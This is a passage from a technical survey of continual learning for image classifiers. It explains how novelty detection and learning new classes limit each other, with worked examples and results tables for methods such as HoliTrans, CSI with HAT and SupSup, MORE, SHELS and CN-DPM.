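| Test | System | Accuracy | AUROC | Novel inputs accepted as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Pro-KT | 77.9% | 0.75 | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | HoliTrans | 85.1% | 0.86 | 19% |
| CORe50, objects filmed in changing conditions | Pro-KT | 63.5% | 0.68 | 45% |
| CORe50 | HoliTrans | 74.8% | 0.75 | 10% |

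Pro-KT's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.75 in this set-up, far below the 0.91 its own paper reported under different conditions. HoliTrans's lead may therefore not hold in other set-ups, and the thesis systems have still not been compared on the same test with few examples.

### Why a false alarm is hard to undo

All these methods assume that the new class is real. In the earlier base-rate example, about 85 per cent of the flagged pictures showed known species, so a system that learned from its flags without a human check would learn mostly from mistakes. In *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025), even confident machine-made labels lowered final accuracy by 9.75 per cent on average, compared with human labels, in tests on cars, aircraft and pets.

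Suppose the system rejects 100 photos of zebras in fog as unknown and learns them as a new species. Each training step on them lowers the zebra score of pictures that show zebras. If the network's weights change, there is no separate record of what it learned from these photos and what it learned from the porcupines added later. An engineer can restore an earlier copy of the network, but that also removes the porcupines, and the system can relearn them only if someone kept their pictures. Replay would keep training the network on the wrong labels, and a weight penalty would make the mistake harder to correct.

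The false class can also hide new species. The detector may now assign a leopard in fog to the "fog" class and accept it as known, so the warden never sees the picture.

Frozen features make the error easier to repair. If the system stored the count $n$, average $\mu$ and scatter matrix $S$ of each class, as TAP does, it can merge the false class $b$ into the zebra class $a$ exactly:

$$\mu = \frac{n_a\mu_a + n_b\mu_b}{n_a+n_b}, \qquad S = S_a + S_b + \frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b}(\mu_a-\mu_b)(\mu_a-\mu_b)^\top$$

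In one dimension, suppose 900 clear zebras have average 0 and scatter 900, and 100 foggy zebras, mistaken for a new class, have average 5 and scatter 100. Merging the two classes gives average 0.5 and scatter 3,250, the same as if all 1,000 pictures had been labeled correctly from the start. But if the false class also contains a few foggy aardvarks, its sums can't be separated by animal without the original pictures, which an exemplar-free system has deleted.

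## Why detection and learning limit each other

A detection error can damage what a system has learned, as with the foggy zebras. Detection and learning also depend on each other when no new species appear. Suppose the camera first learned zebra, buffalo, elephant and lion, later learned aardvark, porcupine and leopard, and never had pictures of both groups at once. To name an aardvark correctly, the part of the system that learned the first group has to treat the aardvark as unfamiliar, even though the system as a whole has already learned the species.

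Kim and colleagues built a theory of class-incremental learning on this observation. They first published it in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022), and a later version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* extends it to classes the system has never learned.

### Two factors in every classification

Let $X_{k,j}$ be the set of all pictures that show class $j$ of task $k$, and $X_k$ the set of all pictures that belong to task $k$. Kim and colleagues call these sets domains and start from two premises:

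1. The domains of two classes in the same task do not overlap.
2. The domains of two tasks do not overlap.

Every picture of a learned class then has exactly one correct task and one correct class, and the probability of a class is a product:

$$P(x \in X_{k,j}) = P(x \in X_{k,j} \mid x \in X_k)\; P(x \in X_k)$$

The first factor, within-task prediction, is the probability the system would give a class if it were told the task number. The second, task prediction, is the probability it gives to that task. If the system gives an aardvark picture a 0.8 probability of belonging to the second task and, within that task, a 0.9 probability of being an aardvark, its overall probability for aardvark is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

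The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the correct answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses of the two factors add up. For factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the losses are 0.1054 and 0.2231, and their sum is 0.3285, which is −ln 0.72. A system can therefore improve its classification by improving either factor. The theory applies to any trained model, however it was trained.

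In practice, the second factor is usually the weaker one. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, HAT, which shields the neurons that earlier tasks depend on, classified 84.0 per cent of pictures correctly when it received the task number and 41.1 per cent when it did not.

### From task prediction to novelty detection

Each task can have its own detector, which outputs a probability $d_k(x)$ that picture $x$ belongs to task $k$. Its loss is $-\ln d_k(x)$ if the picture belongs to the task and $-\ln(1-d_k(x))$ if it does not. Kim and colleagues call this closed-world detection, because the unfamiliar pictures come only from other tasks the system has learned.

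Good task prediction provably gives good detectors, and the reverse also holds. To show the first direction, each task's predicted probability serves as its detector. If the correct task has probability 0.8, the others share the remaining 0.2, so no detector for a wrong task outputs more than 0.2 and no detector has a loss above 0.223.

For the other direction, divide each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs:

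$$P(x \in X_k) = \frac{d_k(x)}{\sum_i d_i(x)}$$

If the first group's detector gives the aardvark 0.3 and the second group's gives it 0.9, the second task gets 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. Suppose the detector for task $k$ has a loss of at most $\delta_k$, and $c$ is the correct task out of $T$. The loss of task prediction is then limited by

$$H_{\text{task}}(x) \le e^{\delta_c} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

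Adding the within-task loss gives a limit on the whole classifier's loss. Kim and colleagues conclude that good within-task prediction and good detection are together necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

### More tasks need better detectors

The sum in the bound has one term for each task, so if every detector has the same loss $\delta$, the bound simplifies to $T(e^{\delta}-1)$, which is roughly $T\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The following figures use $\delta = 0.05$.

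| Tasks | Upper bound on the loss of task prediction | Lowest possible probability of the correct task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 68% |
| 100 | 5.1 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 51 | 2% |

The last column shows why small errors add up. With a loss of 0.05, the correct detector can output as little as 0.951 and each wrong one as much as 0.049. With ten tasks, the nine wrong outputs add up to at most 0.44, so the correct task keeps at least 0.951/1.390, or 68 per cent, of the total. With 100 tasks, the wrong outputs can add up to 4.83. Keeping the bound at 0.51 would then require each detector's loss to fall to about 0.005, and with 1,000 tasks to about 0.0005. A system that relies on this guarantee while adding classes without limit therefore needs detectors that keep improving.

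The bound is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be lower. At 100 tasks, the bound already exceeds 4.6, the loss of a system that gives all tasks the same probability, so it is no longer a useful guarantee. It also assumes that every wrong detector errs as much as its loss allows on the same picture. Most detectors would probably reject an aardvark easily, and only those for similar animals would come close to accepting it. If ten of the 100 detectors, including the correct one, had a loss of 0.05 and the other 90 had 0.001, the bound would be 0.61 instead of 5.1.

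Without announced boundaries, it is less clear what counts as a task. Kim and colleagues point out that their analysis also holds for tasks with a single class and for streams in which old classes return. If one portion of data contains dogs, cats and tigers and the next contains dogs, computers and cars, they treat the later dogs as extra examples for the first task. A system that adds classes one at a time can therefore make each class its own task, so within-task prediction is trivial and accuracy depends entirely on detection. CN-DPM, which adds expert networks without announced boundaries, has a related weakness in choosing the right expert.

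### What "necessary" means here

The proof that detection is necessary builds detectors from a good classifier. Suppose the classifier gives the aardvark picture probabilities of 0.72 for aardvark, 0.05 for porcupine, 0.03 for leopard and 0.20 for the four older species together. The first three add up to 0.80, which can serve as the output of the detector for that group. The detector for the older species outputs 0.20. Both detectors have a loss of 0.223, less than the classifier's 0.329.

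In essence, the theorem means that a good classifier contains a good detector. The proof does not require training a detector, and a classifier trained on all the pictures at once would satisfy the theorem without a separate detection step. Kim and colleagues accept that the detector may be only implicit. They present the theorem as a description of what a finished model has to achieve, and leave open how to train it.

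The sufficiency result is more useful to an engineer, who can train a detector for each task separately, without pictures from other tasks. The result limits how much accuracy the combination can lose, but it does not guarantee that such detectors can be trained. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) note in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* that the theory also left open whether class-incremental learning is learnable.

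### When domains overlap

The second premise fails when the same picture could belong to two tasks. Suppose 60 per cent of the dark blurs at the waterhole are buffalo, 40 per cent are aardvarks, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The best possible classifier gives exactly these probabilities, and its average loss on the blurs is 0.67. The product rule still holds, but no detector can bring this loss close to zero.

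Dividing an old class more finely causes a different kind of overlap. If the staff first teach the camera "zebra" and later add "mountain zebra", every picture of a mountain zebra belongs to both tasks. Kim and colleagues' treatment of the returning dogs does not help here, because the new label does not repeat the old one. Somebody has to decide whether the new class replaces part of the old one.

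Fang and colleagues proved that overlap also limits what a detector can learn. However, they conjecture that detection may be learnable in some special cases when there are several known classes that also overlap with each other.

### Classes the system has never learned

Closed-world detection only separates learned tasks from each other. If the first task were recognizing zebras and the second recognizing buffalo, detectors could do this perfectly by checking for stripes. But an aardvark has no stripes, so the buffalo detector would accept it. Kim and colleagues state that ordinary class-incremental learning needs only closed-world detection, and that this does not imply open-world detection, in which unfamiliar pictures may show anything.

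Their extension adds an imaginary task with a single class, "none of the learned ones". Its probability is

$$P(\text{novel}) = \frac{\prod_k (1-d_k(x))}{\sum_k d_k(x) + \prod_k (1-d_k(x))}$$

If a picture of a hyena arrives and the two detectors output 0.05 and 0.10, the product of one minus each output is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Dividing this by the sum of the two outputs and the product, 1.005, gives an 85 per cent probability of novelty. Kim and colleagues prove that this extended task prediction has a small loss if every detector also has a small loss when rejecting pictures from outside all the learned tasks.

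That condition is the hard part, because no pictures of hyenas are available to train or test the detectors. The theory moves the problem to the individual detectors, where Fang and colleagues' learnability results apply.

The number of tasks also matters much more in this case. With ten detectors that each give the hyena 0.049, the probability of novelty is 55 per cent. With 100, it drops to 0.14 per cent, while each learned task gets about 1 per cent, so the system would accept a hyena that each of its detectors rejects with 95 per cent confidence. The bound that Kim and colleagues derive for novel pictures rises from 0.80 at ten tasks to more than 700 at 100. Another way of combining the detectors might prevent this drop in the probability of novelty, but any rule must handle many small chances of wrongly accepting the same picture.

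### Methods built on the theory

Kim and colleagues used the theory to modify HAT and SupSup, two methods that nearly eliminate forgetting when given the task number. They replaced the training of each task with that of a novelty detector called CSI. SupSup keeps a network's weights fixed and learns which of them to use for each task. CSI pulls pictures of one class together in feature space and treats copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as extra classes, which stand in for unfamiliar pictures. The combined system classifies a picture by picking the class with the highest score across all tasks.

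These are the results on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks.

| Method | Detection AUROC | Accuracy with the task number | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 0.777 | 84.0% | 41.1% |
| HAT with CSI | 0.845 | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| SupSup | 0.792 | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| SupSup with CSI | 0.868 | 93.0% | 65.1% |

CSI improved both factors, so the gain in the last column did not come from detection alone. Any picture classified correctly without the task number would also be classified correctly with it. Dividing the last column by the one before it therefore gives the share of pictures classified correctly with the task number that are also assigned to the right task. For HAT this share rises from 49 to 69 per cent, which accounts for most of the improvement.

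Averaged over five tests, HAT with CSI reached 59.7 per cent and SupSup with CSI 61.2, against 47.7 for BiC, the best earlier method. CSI alters its training pictures heavily, so Kim and colleagues checked whether this gave it an unfair advantage by applying the same alterations to three strong competitors. All three got worse. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that more varied training causes more forgetting when nothing protects the weights.

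A second experiment provides weaker support for the theory. Kim and colleagues applied ODIN, a detector that adjusts a finished network's scores without retraining, to 13 continual learners. AUROC and accuracy moved in the same direction for 12 of them on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, but in opposite directions for four on CIFAR-10. For HAL, a replay method, AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.763 while accuracy rose from 32.8 to 44.8 per cent.

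One reason for such exceptions is that AUROC measures each detector separately, whereas the classifier has to compare their outputs. Suppose the first group's detector scores its own animals around 100 and all others around 50, while the second group's detector scores its own animals around 10 and all others around 0. Both have a perfect AUROC of 1. Yet an aardvark from the second group gets 50 from the first detector and 10 from the second, so the system places it in the first group. Kim and colleagues correct this by learning a scale and an offset for each task from a few stored pictures. The correction raised the average accuracy of HAT with CSI to 62.1 per cent and that of SupSup with CSI to 61.7 per cent.

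Their third method, MORE, stores up to 2,000 old pictures. Unlike ordinary replay, it puts them into an additional "unknown" class when it trains each new task's classifier. It also starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. To keep pretraining from leaking information about the test classes, Kim and colleagues first removed the 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that resembled them. MORE averaged 71.6 per cent accuracy, against 68.3 for the best competitor. With half as many stored pictures, it scored 71.4, while DER++, the best ordinary replay method, fell from 66.9 to 62.2.

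MORE's lead was smaller on classes not yet learned. When Kim and colleagues treated the classes of all later tasks as novel, MORE averaged an AUROC of 0.822. A method called MUC reached 0.810, although its accuracy was almost 13 points lower. A system can thus become much better at telling its own tasks apart with little improvement in recognising new classes.

Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that an ordinary novelty detector is not the best tool for predicting which task a picture belongs to, because it ignores the information the system has about its other tasks, such as stored pictures. Their method uses this information in a likelihood ratio, which compares how well a picture fits one task with how well it fits the alternatives. When the system has to detect a new category, such as hyenas, it has no such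 information about that category.

### Forgotten animals look new

Learning also affects detection, because learning each new class changes the network that the detector's scores come from. Aljundi and colleagues were the first to study this effect, in *Continual Novelty Detection*. After each stage of learning, they divided the test pictures into three sets: pictures the network still classified correctly, pictures of classes it had not yet learned, and pictures it had once classified correctly but now got wrong.

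In one test, a network learned 200 classes from TinyImageNet in ten stages. It became worse at detecting novel classes from stage to stage, even though the "known" set contained only pictures that it still classified correctly. At the last evaluation, the highest softmax probability separated novel pictures from those of earlier stages with an AUROC of 0.64 when the network had no protection against forgetting, and 0.75 and 0.77 with two protective methods. For the classes of the most recent stage, however, the unprotected network scored 0.80 and the protected ones 0.74 and 0.77, because the constraints that preserve old classes also make new ones harder to learn.

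The detectors could hardly distinguish forgotten pictures from novel ones. Late in the TinyImageNet sequence, the softmax score had an error of 46 to 50 per cent under most learners, and guessing would give 50 per cent. In another test, the eight stages came from very different collections, such as flowers, cars and house numbers, and the best detector had an error of only 1 to 4 per cent. The animals at the waterhole resemble each other more than flowers resemble house numbers, so a zebra that the network has forgotten would probably end up in the warden's folder beside the first hyena. A system that works without a warden might open a second zebra category.

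Aljundi and colleagues also found that the plain softmax score usually beat more elaborate detectors. Detectors that rely on stored summaries did badly because later training had shifted the features those summaries described. A generative network trained as a detector forgot earlier classes.

In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of test on a larger scale, with four continual learners, 15 detectors and six sets of novel pictures. They froze the learners before adding the detectors, so detection could not reduce accuracy. As the number of classes grew, the networks more often assigned lower confidence to pictures from their oldest classes than to novel pictures, and more often placed novel pictures in the classes they had learned last. Detection declined quickly during the first stages and then levelled off, while classification accuracy kept falling.

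Absolute performance was poor. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones, FPR95 averaged about 90 per cent for each of the four learners. At that rate, the camera in the base-rate example would flag about ten of its 100 novel pictures, along with 495 known ones. Miao and colleagues' own detector, trained on blends of pictures to counteract both errors, had the best average results in every comparison, but its FPR95 on ImageNet was still 87 per cent. All the networks were small and trained from scratch, so current models could probably do better.

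Higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection either. On CIFAR-100, the two most accurate learners were also the best at detection. But on ImageNet, the learner WA classified more accurately than BiC (52.2 against 49.6 per cent) and had a lower average AUROC (0.670 against 0.694).

### Choosing a learner and a detector together

In the broadest comparison so far, Gupta and colleagues combined 15 continual learners with 14 detectors, then trained six of the learners again with three methods designed to improve detection, for more than 450 combinations. All used ResNet-32, a small network, on CIFAR-100 divided into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. The classes of later tasks served as the novel ones.

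Simple scores were the most reliable: the highest softmax probability, the largest raw score, energy and entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. OpenMax and the Mahalanobis distance, which rely on stored statistics, did worst with almost every learner.

Picking the best learner and the best detector separately did not produce the best pair. The Mahalanobis distance, the weakest detector overall, did best with iCaRL, a replay method that classifies each picture by the nearest class average. It did 12 per cent better with iCaRL than on a network retrained on all the data at every stage. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training built around class averages suits detectors that measure distances. They also cite earlier work in which the Mahalanobis distance did well on networks that used HAT's masks to protect each task's features from change.

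The three training methods changed the learners in different ways. LogitNorm scales each picture's vector of class scores to a fixed length during training. Outlier exposure trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on 300,000 pictures from outside the known classes. PixMix mixes the training pictures with images of fractals. The table gives the changes for ten tasks in points on a scale of 100, with accuracy (averaged over all stages of learning) first and AUROC second.

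| Learner | LogitNorm | Outlier exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | +2.4 / +3.7 | −0.3 / +6.9 | +2.1 / +3.2 |
| ER-ACE, a variant of replay | 0.0 / +0.6 | −6.5 / +0.6 | −2.1 / +0.3 |
| BiC | −24.3 / +2.2 | −6.2 / +7.4 | +1.2 / +3.3 |
| iCaRL | −16.5 / −0.4 | −32.8 / −7.6 | +4.3 / +3.0 |
| LwF, which uses distillation and stores no pictures | −3.1 / −0.8 | −19.3 / −2.0 | +1.7 / +3.0 |
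| DynamicER, which adds capacity for each task | +0.1 / +0.6 | +6.9 / +2.5 | +4.4 / +1.6 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that training for detection generally reduces accuracy, with a few exceptions. In this table, accuracy fell in nine of the 18 combinations. Outlier exposure lowered it for five of the six learners and PixMix for only one, so the loss depends heavily on the method. Outlier exposure also relies on advance information about unfamiliar things, which an open-world system might not have in a suitable form.

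Every learner in this benchmark received a signal when each task began. The detectors that store statistics or thresholds also depended on these signals, because Gupta and colleagues recalibrated them after every task. HAT and SupSup need a signal when a task ends so they can stop changing its weights or masks. In a stream without such signals, the system would have to determine when to recalibrate and which weights or masks to protect.

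## Two systems that find their own boundaries

Two early systems detect on their own when a new class or task has begun. SHELS (2022) switches from classifying to learning when incoming images no longer resemble any known class. CN-DPM (2020) adds a new network when none of its existing ones fits the data well. Both use small networks, mostly trained from scratch on tiny images, whereas later systems use large pretrained models. Their experiments are still worth examining because both gave the system information about class boundaries in ways that are easy to overlook.

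### SHELS: a separate set of features for each class

Gummadi and colleagues wanted each class to have its own set of high-level features, like the child's schemas for dog and horse, while all classes share low-level features such as edges. The name stands for "Sparse High-level-Exclusive, Low-level-Shared". To get the exclusive sets, they changed the last layer so that the score of class $c$ is the cosine between the picture's features and the class's weights $w_c$:

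$$\cos_c(x) = \frac{w_c \cdot \phi(x)}{\lVert w_c \rVert\, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

Training on these scores pushes the features of different classes towards right angles. This separates the feature sets because the preceding layer replaces negative numbers with zero. Two lists without negative numbers are at right angles only if they have no positive number in the same place, as with (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1).

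Unlike other networks, SHELS does not multiply the cosines by a scale before applying softmax. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, even a cosine of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others gives a softmax probability of only 40 per cent with five classes. The loss never gets close to zero, which probably explains why training keeps pushing the classes apart. Gummadi and colleagues tested the effect on five classes of FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. For each pair of classes, they measured the share of active features that belonged to only one of the two. It was 100 per cent for every pair with SHELS, 74 to 100 per cent with scaled cosines, and 57 to 76 per cent with an ordinary last layer. Complete separation is stricter than their definition of exclusive sets, under which dog and horse may share legs, fur and a tail.

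For detection, SHELS drops the cosine's denominator and uses the plain product $s_c(x) = w_c \cdot \phi(x)$. Suppose the features are stripes, black muzzle, horns and heavy build, in that order, with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) for zebra and (0, 0, 1, 1) for buffalo. A typical zebra with features (3, 3, 0, 0) scores 6 for zebra. A kudu with stripes and horns, (3, 0, 3, 0), scores 3 for both classes, so SHELS labels it novel if both thresholds are 5. SHELS also rejects a blurred picture with faint traces of stripes and muzzle, (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0), which scores 0.6 for zebra. Its cosine with zebra would be 1, and Gummadi and colleagues dropped the denominator to avoid inflating such tiny activations. However, the product has no upper limit, so a strange picture that activates the zebra features very strongly counts as extremely familiar.

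Each class has its own threshold, computed from the training pictures of that class that the network classifies correctly:

$$\text{th}_c = \text{mean}(s_c) - \text{std}(s_c)$$

This rule needs no novel pictures, but if the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16 per cent of known pictures would fall below the threshold. At that rate, the camera in the base-rate example would flag about 1,570 pictures of familiar animals a month, compared with 495 before.

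### What SHELS detects and what it loses

In the harder tests, Gummadi and colleagues split the classes in one collection roughly in half, into known and novel. The baseline is an earlier detector that uses scaled cosines, and each figure is an average over ten trials.

| Collection | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, SHELS | Novel pictures rejected, baseline | Novel pictures rejected, SHELS | Known pictures classified correctly, baseline | Known pictures classified correctly, SHELS |
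|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 78% | 98% | 93% | 85% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.74 | 0.79 | 44% | 65% | 84% | 78% |
| Traffic signs | 0.81 | 0.88 | 76% | 81% | 89% | 84% |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.82 | 52% | 69% | 87% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 53% | 60% | 68% | 67% |

SHELS rejected more novel images than the baseline on every dataset but classified fewer known ones correctly. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset of ordinary photographs, its AUROC of 0.70 was barely above the baseline's.

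Gummadi and colleagues also average the accuracies on known and novel pictures, giving them equal weight. By that measure SHELS clearly beats the baseline on digits, with 91.5 per cent against 85.1. If only one picture in a hundred were novel, the baseline would handle 92.4 per cent of all digits correctly and SHELS 85.2.

When the known and novel classes came from different datasets, for example digits as known and clothes as novel, SHELS had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99. In the main results it beat the baseline in six of the eight pairs, but an appendix gives the same numbers with the two systems swapped. The paper's discussion matches the main results, though the size of SHELS's lead on these easier tests is uncertain.

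### Making room for the next class

SHELS learns a new class in neurons that the old classes do not use. To keep some neurons free, the training loss includes a group sparsity penalty, which adds up the lengths of the neurons' lists of outgoing weights:

$$\lambda \sum_l (1-\mu_l) \sum_g \lVert W^l_g \rVert$$

Here $g$ runs over the neurons of layer $l$, and $\mu_l$ rises from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, so the penalty is strongest in the low layers. The penalty's pull on a neuron's weight vector does not weaken as the vector shrinks. The weights of a neuron that contributes little therefore reach zero, and the neuron becomes available for later classes.

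Before learning a new class, SHELS computes the importance $\rho(n)$ of each neuron $n$, which is its average activation over the data so far. It then adds a second penalty for changes to the weights $w_n$ that feed into that neuron:

$$\beta \sum_n \rho(n)\, \lVert w_n - w_n^{\text{old}} \rVert$$

This helps keep the buffalo neurons from drifting while the network learns porcupines, but a buffalo neuron's output could still change if it received input from a formerly idle neuron that now responds to quills. SHELS therefore permanently zeroes all connections from unimportant neurons to important ones.

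Ablation tests on digits confirmed that both penalties matter. The network started with seven digits and learned the other three one at a time. Without group sparsity it had no free capacity, and its accuracy on each new digit stayed at zero. Without the penalty on changes it learned the new digits but forgot the old ones. When Gummadi and colleagues increased sparsity by raising $\lambda$, however, both classification and novelty detection got worse, so they settled on a small value of 0.001. Capacity still ran short, and they added only three of the six remaining kinds of clothing and nine of the 20 remaining traffic signs.

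GDumb, a simple replay method, beat SHELS on digits, clothes and traffic signs. It keeps a small, balanced store of old pictures, in this case 1 per cent of the training data, and trains on it. Combining the two methods improved on SHELS alone but remained slightly behind GDumb. Gummadi and colleagues attribute this gap to the penalty on weight changes gradually using up the network's capacity. They point out that GDumb needs stored data, which privacy rules or limited memory may rule out, and that it cannot detect new classes.

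### The alternating runs

The experiment that justifies "without class boundaries" in the paper's title alternates between detection and accommodation. During detection, the system receives a random sample of test data that is either entirely known or entirely novel. If its confidence that the sample is novel exceeds a preset threshold, it switches to accommodation, where it receives more data from the same new class, learns the class and returns to detection. The novel sample always came in the fourth round, but the system could not use this pattern.

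SHELS found and learned all three new digits in one run and all three new kinds of clothing in another. Gummadi and colleagues compared it with a system that measures Mahalanobis distance to the known classes and adds new classes without changing its features. That system also detected the three digits but missed two of the three kinds of clothing. They think this happened because a new garment shares many features with known ones, so it lies close to them, and because fixed features cannot capture what is new about it.

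Besides the threshold for each class, the switch depends on a second threshold, set at 0.75 for digits and 0.3 for clothes. Gummadi and colleagues state that they tuned their settings on known data only, but they do not explain why the two values differ. The simplest reading of "confidence" is the share of pictures in the sample that SHELS rejects. In the table above, SHELS rejects 98 per cent of novel digits and 65 per cent of novel clothes, so on this reading a threshold of 0.75 would rarely have triggered learning on clothes. A designer who didn't know how closely new garments resemble old ones would have had little reason to choose 0.3.

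### Why a pure batch makes detection easy

A pure batch, in which every picture is known or every picture is novel, makes new classes easier to detect. A detector that flags 16 per cent of known pictures and 65 per cent of novel ones, roughly what SHELS does on clothes, is often wrong about a single picture. In a pure batch of 12, it flags about two pictures if all are known and about eight if all are novel. If the system announces a new class whenever the detector flags at least five of the 12, it is wrong about 3 per cent of the time in either case.

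If only a share $q$ of the batch is novel, the expected share of flagged pictures is

$$p_q = 0.16 + 0.49\,q$$

and in a batch of $n$ pictures its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_q(1-p_q)/n}$. Suppose we want a cut-off that lies two standard deviations above the average for an all-known batch and two below the average for the mixed one. The batch then needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 2\sqrt{p_q(1-p_q)}}{0.49\,q}\right)^2$$

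pictures.

| Share of the batch that is novel | Pictures needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 |
| 50% | 49 |
| 5% | about 3,800 |
| 1% | about 91,000 |

For small shares, halving the share roughly quadruples the number of pictures needed. The camera in the base-rate example takes 10,000 pictures a month, 100 of them novel, so detecting a new species this way would take about nine months of pictures. That estimate assumes the detector flags exactly 16 per cent of known pictures throughout. A slightly foggier month could raise the rate by half a percentage point, as much as the new species does.

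A pure batch also makes learning easier, because after a correct alarm every picture in the batch is an example of the new class and the system doesn't have to sort them. In the camera's month, this detector would flag about 1,650 pictures, and only 65 of them, or 4 per cent, would show the new species.

Researchers have since tried to make their tests harder in this respect. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) includes streams in which as little as 5 per cent of the data is novel, and predicts that these will be the hardest. Rios and colleagues call the case where only one new class appears at a time "trivialized".

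But pure batches do occur naturally in some settings. A robot that finds an unfamiliar object can walk around it and take twenty pictures of it. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (Su, 2026) describes a robot that plans what further evidence to collect about a possible new category and verifies the result before adding the category. A camera trap that takes a burst of pictures each time an animal passes also gets a small pure batch, but pictures in a burst are nearly identical, so 12 of them contain much less evidence than the calculation assumes.

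### CN-DPM: a new expert for data that nothing explains

Two years before SHELS, *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Lee, Ha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different approach that judges pictures one at a time. The method, CN-DPM (Continual Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture), is a growing collection of networks called experts. Each expert $k$ has a classifier, which gives the probability $p_k(y \mid x)$ of label $y$ for picture $x$, and a density model, which gives $p_k(x)$, an estimate of how likely such a picture is among the data the expert has learned. The density model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to a short code and tries to rebuild it.

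When a labelled picture arrives, CN-DPM computes how responsible each expert is for it, using the same product of size and fit as the Chinese restaurant process:

$$\rho_k \propto N_k\, p_k(y \mid x)\, p_k(x), \qquad \rho_{\text{new}} \propto \alpha\, p_0(y \mid x)\, p_0(x)$$

$N_k$ is the amount of data that expert $k$ has received so far, and $p_0$ belongs to an untrained expert with random weights. If an existing expert has the highest responsibility, the existing experts learn from the picture in proportion to their responsibilities. Otherwise the picture goes into a short-term memory, because a network trained on one picture would only memorise it.

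The short-term memory holds 500 or 1,000 pictures, depending on the test. Once it is full, CN-DPM stops taking in data and enters what Lee and colleagues call the sleep phase. It trains a new expert on the stored pictures until training converges, adds the expert to the collection and empties the memory. Old experts never change to make room for new data, so CN-DPM forgets almost nothing. The new expert can use the features of the older ones through one-way connections, which cut the number of weights by 38 per cent on digits without a clear loss of accuracy.

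This procedure assumes that all the pictures in the memory belong to the same expert. Lee and colleagues found this acceptable when neighbouring data are closely related. At the waterhole, aardvarks and porcupines would collect in the same memory, and one expert would learn both. That does little harm if the pictures have labels, since an expert can cover several classes. A species that passes once a month would be a bigger problem, because the memory might take years to fill.

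To classify a picture without a label, CN-DPM lets every expert answer and weights the answers by size and density:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p_k(y \mid x)\, \frac{N_k\, p_k(x)}{\sum_j N_j\, p_j(x)}$$

### Where CN-DPM loses accuracy

Lee and colleagues tested CN-DPM on streams that introduce two classes at a time (MNIST and CIFAR-10) or five at a time (CIFAR-100), and on a stream that switches from handwritten digits to house numbers. The replay method in the table keeps a random sample of old pictures in a memory of the same size. The last two columns show results from ordinary training on shuffled data, without continual learning.

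| Stream | CN-DPM | Replay | Shuffled data, one pass | Shuffled data, up to 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 tasks | 93.2% | 85.7% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| Digits, then house numbers | 94.5% | 94.1% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 45.2% | 44.0% | 62.8% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 20.1% | 10.0% | 20.5% | 73.8% |

CN-DPM beat replay on every stream, most clearly on the longest one, but replay gained more when old tasks came back. When Lee and colleagues repeated the whole sequence ten times, replay overtook CN-DPM on CIFAR-10 (51.4 per cent against 47.1) but stayed behind on MNIST (92.1 against 94.2) and CIFAR-100 (14.5 against 20.7). The repeated sequence is closer to the camera's situation, because zebras and buffalo constantly return to a waterhole.

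The low score on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from choosing the wrong expert. Given the right expert, the classifier was correct on 88.2 per cent of pictures, but the density models picked the right expert for only 48.2 per cent. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 55.2 and 31.1 per cent. These are the two factors in Kim and colleagues' decomposition, and choosing the expert is again the weaker one. Forgetting was negligible, since the CIFAR-100 classifiers had averaged 55.4 per cent immediately after learning their tasks.

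Each expert has its own density model, so there is no need to train a single network to choose between them, which would itself forget. But each density model learns without any pictures from the other tasks. A small autoencoder has to estimate the probability of whole photographs, and it probably gives similar estimates for photographs of a cat and a dog on similar lawns.

### What the constant α contains

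CN-DPM receives no task boundaries and can in principle create any number of experts. However, Lee and colleagues adjusted α until the system created the number they intended: five for the five tasks of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, 20 for CIFAR-100, and two for the stream that switches collections. The system therefore received the number of tasks indirectly, through α. They also report results for other values of α on MNIST.

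| Natural logarithm of α | Experts created | Accuracy | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −600 | 3.2 | 54.0% | 362,000 |
| −400 | 5.0 | 93.2% | 524,000 |
| 80 | 14.4 | 93.5% | 1.44 million |

In a Chinese restaurant process with $\alpha = e^{-400}$, practically no second table would ever open, so this α cannot express how often new tasks appear. Taking logarithms of the responsibility rule shows its role. If $\ell_k$ stands for the logarithm of $p_k(y \mid x)\,p_k(x)$, a new expert wins when, for every existing expert $k$,

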